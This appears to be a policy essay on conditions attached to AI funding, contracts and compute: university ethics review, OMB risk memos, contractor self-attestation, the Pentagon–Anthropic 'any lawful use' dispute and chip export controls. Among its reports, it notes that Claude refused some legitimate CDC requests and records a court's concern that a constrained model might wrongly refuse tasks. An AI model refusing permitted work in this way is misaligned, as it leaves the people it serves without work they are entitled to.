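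The interviews suggest that "influence" often meant something modest. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change to their project, and two of those described a major one. One engineer said the team might reorganise its whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to affect work they had barely started, five reported no change, and one had already collected the data that worried the panel. That last case supports reviewing projects before funding is released, but it also shows that review at the application stage can come too late.

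There was no control group, and nobody measured the researchers' habits before the review. A few had applied to HAI partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. Stanford could get better evidence by reviewing a random half of the low-risk proposals and asking outsiders to judge all the resulting projects without knowing which had been reviewed. It could also publish how many teams kept their promises. The original plan included a check during each project's annual report to HAI, which would at least provide a chance to ask whether they had.

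Still, the survey is evidence against the common objection that researchers will resent the review as red tape. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who helped found the review, told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* that he had expected this complaint. Few researchers seem to have minded writing a page, and 73% of respondents thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely. A researcher who wants to avoid a scandal has a reason to take the review seriously even if the panel never refuses anyone.

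### Five years of changes, and the problem of scale

The review had covered over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million by November 2024, its organisers told the US National Science Foundation in a letter (Stanford HAI, 2024). Researchers complained in the first year that a blank page gave them too little guidance, so the form now prompts them with common risks and questions, such as whose interests the project leaves out and what might happen if the model malfunctions. The organisers also record each project's risks and proposed remedies. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%.

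The form clearly had an effect in at least one case. A team designing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised from the examples on the form that someone could use the tool to find poisons. The team promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted stronger measures, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, but found the existing guidance inadequate. They voluntarily returned to the panel, which led the panel to develop its own framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The team needed the panel to tell it that its first answer wasn't good enough, which a checklist wouldn't have done.

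Stanford HAI gives no count of refusals and no new measure of whether projects changed, so five years of experience have shown mainly that a university can keep such a review running. A national review would be harder to run. David Magnus, a bioethicist and another founder, pointed out that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. The organisers suggest that the National Science Foundation could add one or two reviewers to its existing panels instead of setting up a separate process.

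The European Union has handled larger numbers of proposals by reviewing them in stages. The first stage was self-attestation. Every applicant to its Horizon 2020 research program filled in an ethics checklist and had to explain any issue they declared. For one set of grants, staff at the European Research Council then looked over proposals that raised no obvious issue and decided whether they needed a fuller check, so an applicant who overlooked a risk could still face questions about it. At least two independent experts carried out the fuller check, and the most serious or complex cases went on to a longer assessment, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Stanford's panel reads every proposal that HAI wants to fund, whereas the European system saves its experts' time by relying on staff to recognise which proposals need them.

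### What US grant notices ask of AI projects

Federal agencies seldom ask for anything like this. Bateyko and Levy counted only nine grant programs with criteria or conditions specific to AI, and most of those asked for information or restricted the use of AI. The Department of Energy asked applicants to describe their methods and name the people responsible. The Library of Congress barred grantees from using tools such as ChatGPT to write educational materials. An Environmental Protection Agency program on water pollution would not fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning.

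Only a few of these conditions would have let an agency determine whether a system was safe. The best example is a 2018 program from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, for AI tools to combat human trafficking. It required grantees to hand over their prototypes at the end so that a third party could audit them. By contrast, the State Department restricted AI projects in one program partly because it had no expert who could evaluate them. The restriction was blunt, but a more detailed condition is of little use to an agency that can't judge the evidence.

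The lack of conditions elsewhere matters because not all the AI in these grants is trivial. Bateyko and Levy identified 25 notices in areas where the federal government considers AI potentially high-impact, including law enforcement, education and healthcare. One concerned predicting which people on probation or parole would reoffend. A federal agency that used such a system itself might have to test it first and monitor it afterwards. But those rules exempt grants, so a state agency could use federal money to build a similar system without meeting them.

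The exemption seems to have been deliberate. Advocacy groups asked the Biden administration to extend its 2024 rules to grants, but it declined and suggested only that agencies could apply them voluntarily. The Trump administration's 2025 replacement kept the exemption. The Biden administration did apply its biosecurity controls to grant funding, which suggests that nothing about grants prevented it from doing the same for AI.

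There are reasonable grounds for limiting these conditions. Grants are supposed to give researchers freedom, and a small non-profit that uses AI to clean up a spreadsheet shouldn't need an impact assessment. Compliance rules can also discourage good applicants who can't afford specialist staff. But these are reasons to match the condition to the risk, and they don't explain why the reoffending program had no condition of its own. The count also omits NIH and the National Science Foundation, probably because they publish their notices elsewhere, so it provides little evidence about basic AI research.

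### Why agencies rarely withhold money

Even a well-written condition depends on an agency's willingness to enforce it. Agencies act far more readily on procedural lapses than on substantive breaches, partly because a missing receipt is much easier to prove than a biased algorithm. An agency that accuses a police department of using an unfair prediction system has to obtain the system, test it and defend its definition of fairness, probably against the department's lawyers.

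Many agencies never get as far as accusing a grantee of a breach. The Federation of American Scientists memo says senators called for a pause on grants for predictive policing after finding that the Justice Department had failed to check whether police forces' use of AI complied with civil rights law. Compliance was already a condition of the grants. Grant officials often have too many recipients to watch closely, and they may lack the training to recognise a problem. In the model, d is then so low that it hardly matters what the agency would do after finding a breach.

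Withholding funds can also hurt the wrong people. If HUD had cut off funding to the housing officials who misused their cameras, the tenants might have lost money meant to protect them from crime. Foreign aid donors face the same dilemma, and it is worse when the recipient is a local government providing a service that people need. A researcher's late manuscript doesn't raise this problem, because the researcher can usually fix it in an afternoon. Timing also limits enforcement, because agencies can rarely add new rules once a grant has begun, and the grantee may keep using a faulty AI system long after the money runs out.

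The Federation of American Scientists proposes that Congress require agencies to cut off funding to grantees who repeatedly or seriously violate AI terms, and give investigators with AI expertise the power to look into them. The investigators would make violations more likely to be detected, which seems clearly useful. A compulsory cut-off is riskier, because an official who fears that it would hurt tenants or patients may avoid finding a breach. The memo also recommends letting grantees dispute penalties, which might make officials more comfortable imposing them.

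NIH's treatment of missing papers suggests a milder approach. An agency funding a high-risk AI system could withhold the next year's money until an independent tester uploaded a passing result. The grantee would know the test in advance, and officials would find it easier to impose a delay of a few weeks than a permanent loss. But the test would have to be good. When the National Institute of Justice ran a contest to forecast reoffending, researchers complained that its scoring encouraged trivial solutions that exploited the metrics but couldn't work in practice. Tying grants to such a score would reward systems that are useless to a parole board.

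## Government contracts that require or forbid AI safeguards

The US government asks more of federal agencies that use AI themselves than of the grantees they fund. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known to officials as M-25-21, sets safety conditions for these agencies. It was issued by Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It covers AI that agencies buy as well as AI they build, so its conditions also affect the companies that sell it to them.

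### Seven practices and a duty to stop

The conditions apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. A use can count as high-impact even if a person reviews every decision. Some uses, such as diagnosing patients, count by default unless an official explains in writing why they shouldn't.

For each high-impact use, the agency must assess the system's likely effects, test it before deployment, and monitor it afterwards. It must also train the staff who operate the system, keep suitable human oversight, give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, but that person works for the same agency. A named official then signs to accept the risk.

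Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document all this, and they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that falls short. The gate therefore applies for as long as a system is in use. It doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the seven practices. Small, temporary pilots are exempt too if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

The chief AI officer can also waive any of the practices after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. These terms are tighter than those of the Deputy Secretary of Defense's waiver for autonomous weapons, which has no time limit. But the officer is also responsible for promoting AI, and a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk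 describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

The conditions have at least survived a change of government. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the Trump administration merged two Biden-era categories of risky AI into one and kept the waiver process and most of the safeguards. Agencies had therefore been preparing for similar rules since March 2024.

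### What agencies published after the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline and compared their answers with their published inventories of AI uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to report, filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. Those four withdrawals are the best sign that the deadline changed what an agency did, although the inventory doesn't show whether the systems were unsafe or merely unfinished.

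Other agencies reclassified systems from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted the systems from the requirements. The Department of Energy had done this by April with two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But when an agency reclassifies a system at the deadline, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or avoiding the required testing.

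Some of the claims of compliance were premature. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had completed the independent review. There was no information about appeals for the State Department's two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. Homeland Security uses one of the most controversial systems, an app that lets agents identify people by photographing them. The department had been under a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

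Almost no agencies used waivers. FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. The low count may not mean that agencies were meeting the conditions, because they also had easier ways to avoid them. A waiver needs a risk assessment, a report to OMB and a renewal every year. Reclassifying a system needs a written explanation at most, and missing the deadline seems to have had no consequences for the five silent departments. Strict waiver rules may therefore push agencies to reclassify systems or miss the deadline instead.

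### Conditions in the purchase contract

An agency that buys a model usually can't inspect it. In that case, M-25-21 lets the agency test the model by querying it and studying the outputs, or by sending test data to the vendor and receiving the results. With the second method, the vendor grades its own model unless the agency withholds the correct answers.

The companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, requires agencies to make an initial judgment before a purchase about whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses, MeriTalk reports. They can then write testing and monitoring into the contract while the vendor still wants the sale. Vought also advises them to keep rights over their data, stop vendors from training commercial products on it without permission, and avoid depending on a single vendor. Avoiding dependence matters for enforcement because an agency can't credibly threaten to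 stop paying a supplier it has no way to replace.

These memos are too new to show whether vendors tell the truth about meeting such terms. Defence contractors have made similar promises about cybersecurity for much longer.

### When contractors vouched for their own security

From the end of 2017, companies that handled sensitive but unclassified defence information had to meet 110 security requirements, such as controlling who can log in and encrypting data. The Department of Defense largely accepted companies' own assurances that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general checked a small group of contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements. Some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication or strong passwords. The auditors also found that contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before awarding a contract.

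The department first asked for more detailed self-attestation. From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and enter the score in a government database. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, its own consultant told the company that the true score was −142. The company corrected its score in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, according to the Justice Department.

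MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. The act applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, and the MORSECORP case began with such a suit.

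The act adds a penalty that was missing from the earlier model of compliance and doesn't shrink when the company has other customers. In the earlier example, the chatbot company had an $80,000 alternative to its $100,000 payment. Faking compliance saved it $12,000 and carried an expected loss of only $6,000. Suppose the government also sues over one in ten of the shams it detects and recovers three times the full payment. If it detects half of all shams, the expected loss rises by $15,000 to $21,000, and honest work becomes the better choice. Real settlements are usually less severe, but whistleblowers make detection more likely because employees know things that auditors would miss.

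The act punishes false statements, though, not weak security, so it doesn't cover a contractor that honestly reports a terrible score. Lawyers also need a statement precise enough to be false, such as "We have met 106 of 110 requirements." "We provide suitable human oversight" probably isn't precise enough, so an AI contract that copied the loose wording of M-25-21 would be hard to enforce this way.

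Lawsuits also come years after the breach, when an adversary may already have the data. The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began to appear in contracts on November 10, 2025. A company must have the required status before it can win the contract, so the department can enforce the condition without taking any action, as Medicare officials could with uncertified hospitals. In its first year, the program relied mainly on self-assessments, which a senior executive must personally affirm. Under the schedule, many contractors with sensitive information would need outside certification starting November 10, 2026, and the full program would apply two years later.

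Outside certification is expensive, and small suppliers have complained about it from the start. An early version of the program would have required it of every contractor, but the department dropped that plan in 2021 and expects most companies, which hold less sensitive information, to keep assessing themselves. The contractor also chooses and pays its assessor, which gives assessors some reason to be lenient. The department took about eight years to move from accepting signed promises to requiring outside inspections, even though a competent technician can check the requirements one by one. AI safety has no agreed list comparable to these 110 requirements, so a similar scheme for AI would have to begin by writing one.

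### Conditions that loosen safeguards

A buyer can also use a contract to remove a safeguard. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, in the same strategy that set up the Barrier Removal Board. A supplier that accepts this term can't forbid lawful uses. US law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department can rewrite its own directive on them, so it can expand the permitted uses without renegotiating the contract.

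A December 2025 OMB memo sets rules for what large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may output under agency contracts. It carries out an executive order against "woke AI". Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral, which means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments. Vendors show compliance largely by providing documents about how the model works and how people may use it.

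Few people would object to an accurate model, but the order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology. A developer may have trained its model to avoid racial stereotypes for reasons unrelated to party politics, and a cautious vendor might remove that training to protect its sales. Another vendor might write a reassuring document and change nothing, because there is no agreed test of neutrality.

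The administration has also tried to use federal funding against state AI laws. In 2025 some senators wanted states to suspend their AI regulation in return for a share of $500 million in new broadband funding, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. That December the President ordered the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible, as far as the law allowed, for the money left in an existing $42 billion broadband program after states had paid for building networks. Supporters argue that start-ups can't cope with fifty sets of rules. The order did not immediately cut off any state, because the department first had to identify the laws and write the condition. Congress had created the program to build internet connections, which raises the question of whether a condition about AI laws would exceed constitutional limits.

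### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

The hardest test of an "any lawful use" term came when Anthropic refused to sign it. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The most detailed account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts.

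In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

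These limits were weaker than the public argument suggested. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see what the department asked Claude to do, so in effect it relied on the department's own word that it was complying. The company would probably have learned of any violation from the press, if at all.

The department objected to the principle. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, 2026 that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception, and that nobody would want to do that in the middle of a battle. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei had told the department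 that the company had no objection to it. The argument for the department's position is that elected governments decide how to use force within the law, and a supplier's ethical policy has no democratic mandate. Thayer (2026) makes a version of this case for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer writes that a company may decline the government's business, but that military planners face real uncertainty if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

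Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

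Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal designation within a week, and that same day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

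An ordinary buyer can threaten only to withhold its own money, which here was at most $200 million. In his announcement, Hegseth also tried to reduce what Anthropic could earn elsewhere by ordering thousands of defence contractors to drop the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the agreement. That estimate comes from a company seeking relief in court, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation.

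### Two courts, two answers

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. Judges in California and Washington then reached opposite conclusions within a month.

| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defence procurement provision | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
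| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused the contract terms |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 provision concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic was one. The department gave its main justification in a four-page memo written after Hegseth had announced the result. The department warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the undisputed evidence showed that the company can't reach a model once the department has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test each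 new model before use, and that officials were meanwhile discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

The appeals court in Washington gave far more weight to the Secretary's judgment. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the designation. According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. This fear is easier to defend than the fear of sabotage, because a model trained to avoid certain tasks might refuse a legitimate one by mistake, without any bad intent. Something similar happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.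 But the department could have tested for such refusals itself, and the two contractual limits didn't cause them.

The judges' most consequential disagreement was over what the government was punishing. Lin thought it was the public criticism, while the majority in Washington thought it was the refusal of contract terms, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). If the majority is right, the department can label a supplier a security risk for insisting on a safeguard. Anthropic's lawyers told the court in May that a department unhappy with a product can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading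 of the statute, when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The rulings can both stand, because they concern different laws. The government made this argument after losing in August, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Lin's decision blocked the government-wide ban and the order that defence contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, while the Washington decision left Claude excluded from the department's own supply chain. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 20, with the request still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

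Anthropic made concessions during ordinary negotiations, but it kept its two remaining limits under the much larger threat. Amodei had called those limits essential to the company's purpose, so giving them up may have been worse for it than losing billions. The company may also have expected judges to block the worst of the threat, as Lin did provisionally within a month. A smaller supplier that had fewer lawyers and depended more on defence work might have signed. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. If so, outsiders would hear less about safeguards that suppliers trade away.

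Neither court questioned the department's right to choose its suppliers, and Lin expressly left it free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. The department can therefore keep demanding "any lawful use" terms and buy from whoever accepts them. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his employees that the "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal was "safety theater", in effect an accusation of paper compliance. The accusation came from a competitor, and neither ruling settled whether it was true.

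## Access to computing power as the resource withheld

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because it had other customers. A developer that loses its supply of advanced chips has fewer alternatives, however much money it has. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

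### Why chips suit a gate

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a customer, whereas almost anyone can copy a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. A few companies dominate the supply chain, including the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chip factories use.

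It also helps that a developer needs chips before it can start training, because a supplier can then withhold them by doing nothing. Refusing costs the supplier little when chips are scarce, because another customer will take them. A manufacturer has little control over chips it has already sold, but a cloud company that rents them out can cut off a customer halfway through a training run.

### Estimating the size of a training run

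A gate on large training runs needs a way to measure them. The usual estimate uses the model's parameters, which are its adjustable connections, and its training tokens, which are the words and word fragments it learns from:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameter then takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

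Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is almost four times the 10²⁵ threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It is well below the 10²⁶ threshold above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government.

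A second estimate comes from the hardware. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total was about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, within 20% of the first figure. A developer that rented its chips would therefore struggle to hide a run of this size from the rental company.

The formula is harder to apply to models that use only some of their parameters at a time. K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. With 15.5 trillion training tokens, the correct estimate is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting every parameter would give a figure about 30 times too high, so the gatekeeper has to know the model's design. The formula also leaves out later training in which the model practises tasks, and the computation needed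 to run the model.

### Public computing programs

Governments that lend computing power to researchers and small companies can easily attach safety conditions to it. The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Its first call sought research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so safety was mainly a research topic rather than a requirement for every project. The task force that planned NAIRR had recommended an ethics advisory board and a review of proposals for risks to privacy and civil rights, but the pilot does not appear to have made such a review a general condition of access. Its users mainly agree to follow each machine's acceptable-use rules.

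Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers apply through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, which commonly asks applicants about ethics and responsible innovation. Europe's AI Factories, which give start-ups time on public supercomputers, assess ethics and compliance with EU law largely from what applicants write. Reviewers in these programs read proposals, but nobody seems to routinely test the finished models, so applicants come close to certifying for themselves that they meet the safety condition.

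None of the three programs appears to have publicly withdrawn access because a project was unsafe, but public funders have cut users off for other reasons. In 2014 the National Science Foundation's inspector general reported that a researcher had used over $150,000 of supercomputer time at two universities to mine $8,000 to $10,000 worth of Bitcoin. The universities ended the researcher's access, and the foundation suspended the researcher from all federal funding. The mining plainly broke the rules, but operators may not be able to tell an unsafe model from any other research project.

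A stricter condition would still not affect the largest developers. Training Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on up to 16,000 similar chips, would occupy all of Isambard-AI for almost eight months. These programs have leverage over academics and young companies that can't afford commercial prices.

### Checks by cloud companies

Commercial cloud companies supply much more compute. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that these companies verify the identity of their largest AI customers, as banks do with account holders, and report high-risk cases to the government. A stronger version would require the cloud company to refuse a large run until the customer showed it had safeguards, such as an outside test of its previous model.

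US officials have proposed only the weaker version. A draft Commerce Department rule of January 2024 would have made cloud companies verify foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that might help with cyberattacks. It would not have required safety tests or covered American customers, and the department does not seem to have finalised it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs a scheme for checking customers to enforce even its existing chip policies, because otherwise it can't know how Chinese companies use the compute they rent.

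The main objection is privacy. Customers keep trade secrets and medical records on rented machines, and many would leave a provider that read them. Supporters can reply that providers can identify a large training run from billing records and patterns of electricity and network use, without reading customers' files. That answers the objection to measuring a run's size, but a careful developer and a reckless one may use the same amount of electricity, so the cloud company would have to rely on the customer's documents or an outside tester to judge safety.

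A cloud provider can withdraw computing power quickly, but it may not know when a customer is misusing it. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's content, and it acted only after journalists had told it what to look for. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon, so Microsoft's refusal may have mainly changed the unit's supplier rather than curbed its surveillance.

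A rule covering every cloud company would remove that option, but a developer could still divide a training run among several providers or build its own data centre. The largest providers would also have a conflict of interest if they had to decide whether a customer's safeguards were adequate. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while selling it compute, and Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI. Refusing compute to such a customer would reduce both the provider's sales and the value of its investment.

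### Export licences and the condition they enforce

Of these three gates, governments have used only export licences on a large scale against developers that badly wanted the chips. The licences provide the best evidence that withholding compute changes behaviour. But US officials base licensing decisions on where a company has its headquarters and whether its chips might help a foreign military, not on how safely it develops AI. A Chinese developer can't earn a licence simply by testing its models more carefully, so the controls don't show whether a developer would do safety work in exchange for chips.

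The Biden administration came somewhat closer to a safety condition in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Companies and countries could get chips if they accepted "safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Approved data-centre operators would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). These measures were mainly meant to keep chips and models from unauthorised users. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

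At least one buyer has changed its conduct to get chips when it could meet the condition. In 2023 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, said it would phase out Chinese hardware to protect its relationships with American partners, and the US government later approved large chip exports to it. This is a single case, and G42 had other reasons to please the US government. But it is closer to a safety gate than the controls on China are, because G42 could receive the chips by complying.

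### Chips designed to fall just under the limits

The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast as its leading chips but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote software to work around the slower connections.

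A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export licensing office, tightened the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the data-exchange test, so slowing a chip's connections no longer exempted it. The new rules relied on total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400. The H100 scores about 15,800.

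The second redesign gave up much more than the first. The H20 is a poor chip for training, but it kept fast memory, which makes it useful for running trained models. Both times, Nvidia made the change the written rules specified. AI developers would probably respond the same way to a safety condition that set a limit on one test score.

The United States loosened the limits in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review licence applications for certain chips case by case, rather than with a presumption of refusal. This made sales of the H200 possible, which is far more powerful than the H20. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments to China and Macau, at half the number sold for use in the United States, and checks by the buyer to prevent unauthorised remote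 access. None of the conditions concerns the safety tests the buyer runs on its models.

### Renting chips abroad and smuggling them home

Chinese companies could also use chips that never entered China. In 2009 and again in 2014, US officials held that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai that needed a licence to import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia without one.

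Another gap opened in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The announcement left it unclear whether Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries could buy advanced chips without a licence, according to Quartz (2026). A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that exporters still needed licences for such sales under a requirement that predated the rule.

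Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025 and rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. By comparison, Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licensing policy. An Nvidia audit initially failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

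Trade records also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Errors in the records could explain part of the gap. Under US pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. The Associated Press's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes the seizure of servers that the shipper had declared as electric components. The shipment was worth about 0.4% of the gap in the trade records.

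### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the licence requirement to chips in overseas data centres that give Chinese companies a "significant volume" of compute. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, even if the operator takes on Chinese customers only after buying the chips. It exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social networks. A separate provision requires licences for most advanced chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion.

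"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for Llama 3.1, those chips would need about four years to train Llama but less than four months to train K2. The K2 estimate is optimistic, because models like K2 tend to use chips less efficiently, and developers also need compute for experiments. Still, a customer could do useful work below the threshold, and might rent just under that amount at each of several unconnected sites.

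The new rule threatens Moonshot's access to overseas compute. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the company usually releases a major model every six months and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. This forecast is the most direct evidence of how much a developer depends on chips, but it comes from unnamed sources. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so a complete cut-off may not happen for months, if at all.

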